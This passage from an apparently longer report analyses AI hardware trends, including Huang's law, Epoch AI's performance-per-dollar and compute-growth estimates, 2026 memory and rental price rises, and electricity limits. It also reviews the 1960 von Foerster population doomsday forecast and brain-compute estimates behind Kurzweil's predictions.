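| Two dies in one package | none | 2 |

The gain from complex instructions is nearly exhausted. Overhead now takes about 11% of the energy in Nvidia's chips, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by only about 12%.

Skipping zeros works only if developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns) to zero and then retrain the network to recover the lost accuracy. The peak figures include the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. A second die can double a package's speed, but it also doubles the silicon, so it does little for computing per dollar.

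Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before numbers reach one bit. If each doubles or quadruples speed, together they would multiply it by 4 to 16. Dally acknowledged that "some of the easy things have been mined" but expected several more doublings from shorter numbers. He noted that coding techniques can store numbers in less than one bit each on average.

Without shorter numbers, skipped zeros and the second die, the 5,000-fold gain shrinks to 39-fold, a doubling every 2.3 years. Finer transistors alone would have doubled speed every 7.6 years. They are the only source in the table that has kept raising computing per dollar for decades, and those gains are now getting smaller.

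### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law would suggest. Merritt (2023), in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article for Nvidia, credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name and a *Wall Street Journal* column with making it popular. The law has no agreed rate:

- Huang spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which is 625-fold in a decade.
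- The 2020 column, as quoted in *There’s a new law going on*, says that performance more than doubles every two years, which requires only a 32-fold gain in a decade.
- Nvidia's 2023 version is 1,000-fold in a decade.

Nvidia's peak speeds fit the fastest version. They rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 125 trillion in 2017 and 4,000 trillion in 2022. Each five-year gain was about 32-fold, equivalent to doubling every year, so growth did not accelerate. Blackwell was then five times faster after about two years, but the gain per die was only 2.5-fold, which is equivalent to doubling every 1.5 years.

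These figures compare 32-bit operations in 2012 with 8-bit operations in 2022, and half of the 8-bit operations counted are calculations with zeros that the chip skips. On 32-bit numbers, the H100 reaches about 67 trillion operations per second, only 17 times the speed of the 2012 chip, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. Huang's law therefore describes the peak speed of Nvidia's chips on neural networks, but not their speed on a fixed type of calculation.

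It also leaves out price. In 2022 Epoch AI compared the law with the performance per dollar of 470 Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and judged the law "strongly overstated". The main results use 32-bit numbers.

| Group | Number of GPUs | Years for performance per dollar to double | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.54 to 3.13 |
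| Top GPU each month | 57 | 2.95 | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| All with 16-bit figures | 91 | 2.30 | 1.69 to 3.62 |

Overall, computing per dollar grew about 33% a year, faster than most of Coyle and Hampton's estimates for ordinary processors after 2005 but slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. GPUs used in machine learning appear to have improved faster than the full set, but the difference is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which would raise the measured rate even if the technology improved no faster.

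Differences in numerical precision had made earlier estimates hard to compare. In a 2019 study, Bergal found that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years on 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years on 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with an instruction that combines multiplication and addition. Epoch AI distrusted the last figure because it was based on only nine data points.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

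A new chip can offer excellent value while most buyers are still paying for the previous model. To account for this, Epoch AI estimated in 2026 how many units of each of 24 AI chip models were bought by companies in each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025. It then divided the combined speed of all these chips by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation.

To compare chips that use different number formats, it multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, without counting skipped zeros. Both give a score of 16,000 trillion. If halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed, its score therefore stays the same. If the speed quadruples, the score doubles.

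Performance per dollar grew 49% a year on average (90% interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. The quarterly averages below are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
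| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

Performance per dollar grew faster after mid-2024 because buyers were switching to a new generation of chips, Blackwell. In the last quarter, when most had already switched, it grew by less than 3%. Three years of data that include only one such change of generation are not enough to tell whether the underlying growth rate is rising.

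Over a longer period, from 2016 to 2025, performance per dollar also doubled every 1.7 years on average. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar.

The drop from 2.46 years in the 2022 study to 1.7 years may not be an acceleration, because the two studies measured different things. The 2022 study covered GPUs on sale, including gaming GPUs, and counted 32-bit operations. Its interval for machine-learning GPUs, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes 1.7.

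The 2026 study has other limits. It uses theoretical peak speeds, and most of its prices are estimates. It gives every chip except the H100 a single price, so it does not capture those chips' later price changes. The prices cover the chip or module but not the server.

### The forecast of a thousandfold gain by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that studies like these cover too short a period, because a trend fitted to GPUs alone covers a single S-curve and will miss the jump to whatever replaces them. The post extended Kurzweil's twentieth-century curve, which gave a doubling time of 0.93 years by 2023. It projected roughly a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold under steady exponential growth.

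A short series can miss a change of pace. A series that ended in 1984, for example, would have missed the faster growth of the next decade. But the evidence for the curve after 2000 is weak. The post fits it by eye to Kurzweil's own curve and adds one recent product, a $270 AMD graphics card that performs 21.5 trillion operations per second, or 8 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, more than a hundred times as much. Growth from the formula's value for 2000 to the card's implies a doubling time of about 1.5 years, longer than the 1.2 years the formula gives for 2000.

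A former chip designer made a similar point in the comments, using a list of the cheapest computing available at different dates. Performance per dollar rose a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003, again by 2012, and again by 2023. The three steps took 6, 9 and 11 years, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.7. The list covers 26 years and more than one type of hardware, so it is harder to dismiss as too narrow.

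The thousandfold figure, which the post's author stressed was rough, is also higher than the post's own doubling time implies. If the doubling time started at 0.93 years and shortened at the rate in Kurzweil's formula, growth from 2023 to 2030 would be about 230-fold.

Epoch AI's purchase data can be used to test the curve from the year of the forecast. The curve implies that computing per dollar would grow about 8-fold, or three doublings, from early 2023 to late 2025. In the average purchase, it grew only 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings.

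Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI adjusts for the length of numbers and the LessWrong post does not. Counting 4-bit and 8-bit operations equally would roughly double the gain, to about 5-fold. Much of the difference would then come from the one-time switch to 4-bit numbers.

Kurzweil's curve also tracks the most computing a dollar can buy, which an average understates. Google's TPU v6e, the best chip in Epoch AI's data, offers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025 and scores 5.88 on the scale above. The chips that Epoch AI groups as "other" already averaged 1.28 in early 2023, so the best available value improved at most 4.6-fold. That improvement could have kept up with the curve until the TPU v6e appeared in late 2024, but no chip in the data offered better value over the following year.

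Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at the price buyers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer.

Another commenter argued that reported margins of 80% to 90% on the H100 left room for a tenfold price cut. Judging by Nvidia's accounts, the possible cut was smaller. In the year to January 2024, the company had revenue of $61 billion and production costs of $17 billion, so selling at cost would have raised performance per dollar 3.6-fold. If prices also had to cover its $9 billion of research, the gain would have been 2.3-fold. A 3.6-fold gain would lift the average purchase above the curve, but only if late-2025 chips at cost were compared with early-2023 chips at full price. Margins do not affect the growth rate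 if they stay the same.

### Memory and rental prices rose in 2026

The LessWrong post predicted that economies of scale would make chips cheaper as demand for AI grew. In 2026, demand grew faster than supply, and prices rose.

Memory had the largest price increases. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), citing the market researcher TrendForce, gives further increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint that put global DRAM revenue in the third quarter 369% above its level a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%. Average prices had therefore risen about 4.5-fold, although part of this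 may reflect a shift towards more expensive types of memory.

Such an increase in memory prices can cancel much of the progress in processors. If memory makes up 10% of a server's cost and its price rises 4.5-fold, the whole server costs 35% more. The server's performance per dollar would then grow only about 10% in a year when the chips alone improved 49%. SemiAnalysis also found that server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, which led some operators to delay new installations.

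TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce expects their total capital spending to rise 50% in 2027, which would leave about 9% less for everything other than memory than in 2026. IT之家 reports that Nvidia is considering 8 layers instead of 12 in the memory stacks of its planned Rubin Ultra. Each chip would then have a third less memory, and the same supply of memory would be enough for 50% more chips.

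Rents for existing chips rose as well. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market, found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip was no faster, so a dollar rented 28% less computing. Later figures from the investment firm a16z, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show rents up since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 160% for the H200. Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

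The size of the increase depends on the index. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows that advertised prices for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 between October 2024 and November 2026, while those for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The chips on offer within each group changed over that period, so these figures do not track identical products.

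Rents show what users pay for computing, but they are a poor measure of technical progress because a shortage can raise them while the technology improves. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the price of AI tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. She also said that customers were renewing contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rent. Cheaper rents therefore cannot explain the fall in token prices, but better software, more efficient models or lower profit margins might.

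Forecasters expect smaller increases in memory prices in late 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that conventional DRAM prices will rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, below the 20% in IT之家's later report. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists quarterly forecasts for 2027 that add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year.

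## Total computing for AI, and the money behind it, 2012 to 2026

A company that wants more computing does not have to wait for better chips. It can also buy more of them and run them for longer. The number of operations used to train one AI model is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × training time

and the growth rates of the four factors multiply. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current era of AI in 2012, trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. At a third of the cards' peak speed, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a billion times as much, or 30 doublings in under 13 years.

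### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, either from chips and training time, as above, or by counting the additions and multiplications in each network. The two methods differ by 7% for AlexNet. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, though the oldest estimates are reliable only to within a factor of ten.

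This growth came partly from better chips, but mainly because researchers had learned to use more chips at once and their employers were willing to pay for them. Before 2014, most of the systems in the study used one to eight GPUs, while one later experiment in automated network design used 800.

Such growth soon becomes very expensive. OpenAI thought the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. A 3.4-month doubling time means 11.5-fold growth a year. If computing per dollar grew 33% a year, keeping up that pace would raise the cost of the hardware from $5 million in 2018 to $240 billion in 2023 and $2 trillion in 2024. The 2024 figure is twice what OpenAI said the world spent on hardware each year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable.

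Growth fell below the trend almost immediately. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old pace would have produced more than ten doublings. The trend line had been too steep because it ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used far more computing than other systems of its time. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* found slower growth than the old trend for the whole period from 2010 to May 2024, with computing doubling every five to six months.

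Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The doubling time dropped sharply around 2012 and has not clearly shortened since.

Estimates are sparse for the most recent models. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025, because their developers keep the details secret. No public estimate appears to exist for the three models at the top of its capability ranking in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If the trend continued from Grok 4, a leading model in September 2026 would have needed about 3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, but outsiders cannot check whether any of the three used that many.

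### Larger machines and longer runs

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, mostly from company announcements, the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's records. They fitted their trends to the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. The machines' power needs grew 2.0-fold a year, because speed per watt improved only 1.34-fold a year.

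The first and last record-holders show how much of the growth came from size.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57-fold |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7-fold |
| Speed per chip | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 8-fold |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23-fold |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35-fold |

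A dollar spent on Colossus bought only about 1.6 times as much speed as a dollar spent on Summit. This probably understates the progress in chips, because Summit belonged to a government laboratory and public projects often get larger discounts.

At first, the record grew more slowly than the 2.5-fold trend, rising about 1.6-fold a year from June 2019 to June 2022. Growth then sped up to 2.6-fold a year until March 2025, as private companies took over from governments. Leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year over the whole period, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. Frontier, the American government machine that held the record in 2022, cost $600 million, less than a tenth of the price of Colossus. Since August 2024, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

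Longer training accounts for the rest of the growth in training compute. Using each chip's fastest number format, Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading company machines grew 3.0-fold a year. Training runs also lengthened 1.4-fold a year. Together, these increases give 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute, the same as the estimate they cite for the largest training runs from 2018 to 2024.

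Training time cannot keep growing at this rate. A team that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and developers did not add chips faster to compensate, the computing used for training would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

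### Counting every AI chip

Pilz and colleagues' sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI estimates the total from chip sales. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and works out the number of units from estimated prices. It then expresses all chips as H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The figures for Huawei and Amazon are less certain.

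Epoch AI reported in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (9 January 2026) that the world's total computing capacity for AI had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months.

This statement is about the installed stock, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the trend to the computing sold each quarter. Stock and sales grow at the same rate only after sales have grown at a steady rate for some time, and these sales had not. In Epoch AI's table, sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose 5.9-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's success. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

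Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) provides the figures needed to reconstruct the effect on the stock. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The stock tripled that year, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The last row assumes that additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025 and that no chips are retired.

| Year | Added, millions of H100-equivalents | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
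|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7-fold |

Epoch AI found on 18 November 2026 that capacity had actually grown 2.6-fold over a year, close to the figure in the last row. So the world's AI computing capacity is still growing very fast, but its percentage growth rate has been falling since 2024.

Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth slowed further in 2026, but it was not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been waiting for a new generation of chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, from which the company had recorded no revenue by July. By contrast, Google's partner Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped between the second and third quarters.

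### How much is better chips and how much is money

If total computing grows 3.3-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must account for the remaining 2.2-fold (3.3 / 1.49). Measured in doublings, about one-third of the growth came from more computing per dollar and two-thirds from higher spending. At the extremes of the two 90% intervals, spending growth could be as low as 1.6-fold or as high as 3.0-fold a year.

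This calculation mixes a growth rate for the installed stock with one for new purchases. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because the 3.3-fold trend also comes from quarterly sales, but the two series cover different years. With the newer sales figure, spending grows about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49). This agrees with the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which has been growing roughly 70% a year.

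Averages over several years also hide a change in what drove the growth. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for spending on AI chips add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars.

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
| Computing bought | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

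In 2024 buyers got more computing mainly by spending more. In 2025 spending grew much more slowly, but the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips nearly doubled the computing each dollar bought. If the next generation of chips brings a smaller improvement, growth in computing will again depend mainly on increased spending.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

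If AI spending starts at 1% of world output in 2026 and grows 70% a year while the world economy grows 5% in money terms, it would reach 11% of world output by 2031 and 29% by 2033. All investment worldwide, including housing, roads and factories, now makes up only about a quarter of output. AI spending could therefore grow at this rate for a few years but not for a decade, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

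The companies' finances may become a limit sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from shareholders to keep expanding.

Total computing would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. If companies spent the same amount on chips every year from 2026, and each dollar bought 49% more computing than the year before, the stock in the table above would still grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028. Its growth rate would keep falling towards 49% a year.

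An individual AI developer's computing can grow faster than the world total for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, but at the end of 2025 it still used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing could grow little faster than the total, and continued fourfold growth would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. If that spending started at 1% of world output, it would reach 17% after three years.

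### Electricity

AI computing power is growing faster than chip efficiency, so electricity use is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold by late 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.34-fold, power use grows 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the chips alone would need about 230 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly half of current average electricity use in the United States.

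Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. If their trends continued to June 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money but would struggle to get that much power at one site. Developers can split a training run between sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. This spreads the load over several local grids but doesn't reduce the total.

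There are signs of strain in the United States. Developers added 25 gigawatts of data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, partly because of long queues for grid connections, according to an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by the American Public Power Association. But announced projects totalled 241 gigawatts, up from 93 a year earlier, and a third of this was under active development.

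So far, power has not stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the record for computing capacity will double in about 11 months, compared with every seven months since 2024.

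### Cautious investors and rising revenue

Spending growth could also slow well before money or electricity runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see returns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build. A tenfold step every two years is 3.2-fold growth a year, but if each step takes three years, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year.

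Those who expect spending to continue point to revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Its computing costs were reportedly doubling to $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year, which its revenue could cover. In August Epoch AI cited Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in leading developers' computing.

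One company's ability to pay its computing bill does not show that the whole industry can earn back its investment. AI chips probably last three to six years. If a $1 trillion yearly budget went entirely on equipment that lasts that long, the owners would need $170 billion to $330 billion a year to recover the cost of one year's purchases, before paying for electricity and staff. Anthropic's revenue in May would cover a quarter of that at most. However, sales of AI models are only part of the return. The five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Companies such as Meta also use AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and that use pays for itself through advertising.

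## Predicted dates for a threshold, and how they have fared

Forecasters have used growth curves to predict the date of a threshold in two ways. Some fit a hyperbola and take the date at which it becomes infinite. The best-known such date is 13 November 2026, which came from a hyperbola for world population. Others pick a level, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve will reach it.

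### Infinite population on a Friday in November

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual model of a population with limited food. Each extra fruit fly in a milk bottle leaves less for the others, so growth slows and the number of flies levels off. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate. People form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at producing food and removing dangers. In later versions of the idea, invention drives population growth. More people have more ideas, which lead to better techniques that feed more people, who then have more ideas.

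If N is the number of people, their growth rate is then a0·N^(1/k), which rises with N. This gives

dN/dt = a0·N^(1 + 1/k)

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. With k so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling uses up about half of the time left.

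The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his coauthors also joked that their formula put a hypothetical Adam about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and reassured readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve because "they will be squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless presented von Foerster as an earnest prophet with scholarly equations.

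The formula matched the data well until the 1990s. The actual figures below are University of Maryland's, except for 2023, which is Yakovenko's.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2012 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still above the predicted curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below the curve from about 1993. Either way, the growth rate fell below the formula's rate before the total fell below the curve. By 1994 the formula required growth of about 3% a year, while actual growth from 1950 to 1999 averaged 1.8%. Population stayed near the curve for so long despite this slower growth because it had previously been above it.

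The fit failed because people had fewer children, even though they could have fed more. Von Foerster and his co-authors had wanted governments to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and according to IBTimes UK the world's birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

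The formula would have failed even if family size had not changed. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each had a child every year, and nobody died, the population would grow 25% a year. The formula gives a higher rate from late 2022 onwards, so it had to break down at least four years before the date it predicted.

### How firmly the data fixed the date

Von Foerster and his co-authors claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the 2026 doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such stability over a thousand years would be strong evidence for their formula, but Yakovenko's newer data do not support the claim. He found that a single hyperbola describes population only from about 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The earlier data fit a slower curve that doesn't become infinite until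 3130, so a prediction made from them in 1700 would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries.

Even with three more centuries of data, the date depends on the exponent k. Yakovenko cites an earlier study of population up to 2000, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in which an infinity in 2030 needed an exponent of 0.88, one in 2040 needed 1.01, and one in 2050 needed 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?*, a tutorial on the model, gets a reasonably good fit with doomsday in 2100 and k at 1.17. Moving the date later while raising the exponent produces nearly the same curve over the years with data. The published margin of 5.5 years therefore covers only the scatter of the population estimates around one formula, not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

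### Did falling birth rates cancel a wider acceleration?

According to one popular argument, the failed forecast also explains why a technological singularity did not arrive. For most of history, the world economy took less and less time to double, a trend that, if continued, would have led to infinite output early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking, and growth has been roughly steady since.

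On this account, the older pattern of acceleration depended on population growth. Extra food supported more people, who produced more inventions, which in turn produced more food. Industrial economies instead turned much of their extra output into machines and higher incomes. Machines such as tractors raised output, but they didn't produce new inventions as additional people had. Once population stopped accelerating, so did technology, and forecasts that extrapolated the old trend no longer had a basis.

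The timing is a problem for this argument because population did not fall below von Foerster's curve until the 1990s, three decades after the supposed effect on the economy. The earlier fall in birth rates in the rich countries, where most research took place, cannot explain a break in 1960 either, because a child who was not born in 1965 would have started work as a researcher around 1990.

The number of researchers can also grow much faster than the population. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while world population about doubled. Transistor counts still grew at a constant rate because progress became harder, and the argument needs a similar difficulty to explain why the extra researchers did not speed up the whole economy.

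The long economic record is also not fully independent of the population record. Most people lived near subsistence before modern times, so historians' estimates of early output are largely population multiplied by a roughly constant income. A hyperbola in the population series will therefore also appear in the output series.

In Nordhaus's data, computing per dollar barely improved before 1945, when population growth was speeding up, and improved fastest after 1985, when population growth was slowing. The end of hyperbolic population growth did not stop computing from speeding up, though one technology can behave differently from the whole economy.

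### How many operations a second is a brain?

Forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware need an estimate of the brain's computing power, and published estimates span many orders of magnitude.

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, which he got by scaling up from the number of neurons instead of from size.

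Kurzweil counted connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He put most weight on an estimate based on signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

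Kurzweil's estimate is higher than Carlsmith's mainly because of the firing rate. Both allow for 10¹⁴ connections, but Kurzweil assumes each one calculates 200 times a second, at least 200 times as often as Carlsmith assumes neurons fire.

Moravec's estimate is also low because he was asking how much computing an efficient program would need to do the brain's job. He said his figure was probably too small to simulate actual neurons. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, while a real neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. Carlsmith also objects that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it adapts to different lighting and anticipates movement. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives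 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. But these networks may use far more operations than the task requires, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

None of these methods measures how many operations a brain performs, since a brain does not run on instructions or floating-point numbers. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks needed to replace a steel bridge, where an engineer can find a number that would be enough but the steel bridge has no true number of bricks.

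### A human brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's predictions about the price of hardware matching a human brain varied. *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), a post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way that lists dates from the 2001 essay, gives "one Human Brain capability for $1,000 in 2023". In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier the same year, quoted in *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, Kurzweil said that the hardware would cost $1,000 by 2020 and that the software would take until around 2030. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything* also gives 2020 for the hardware, but with a lower target of 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

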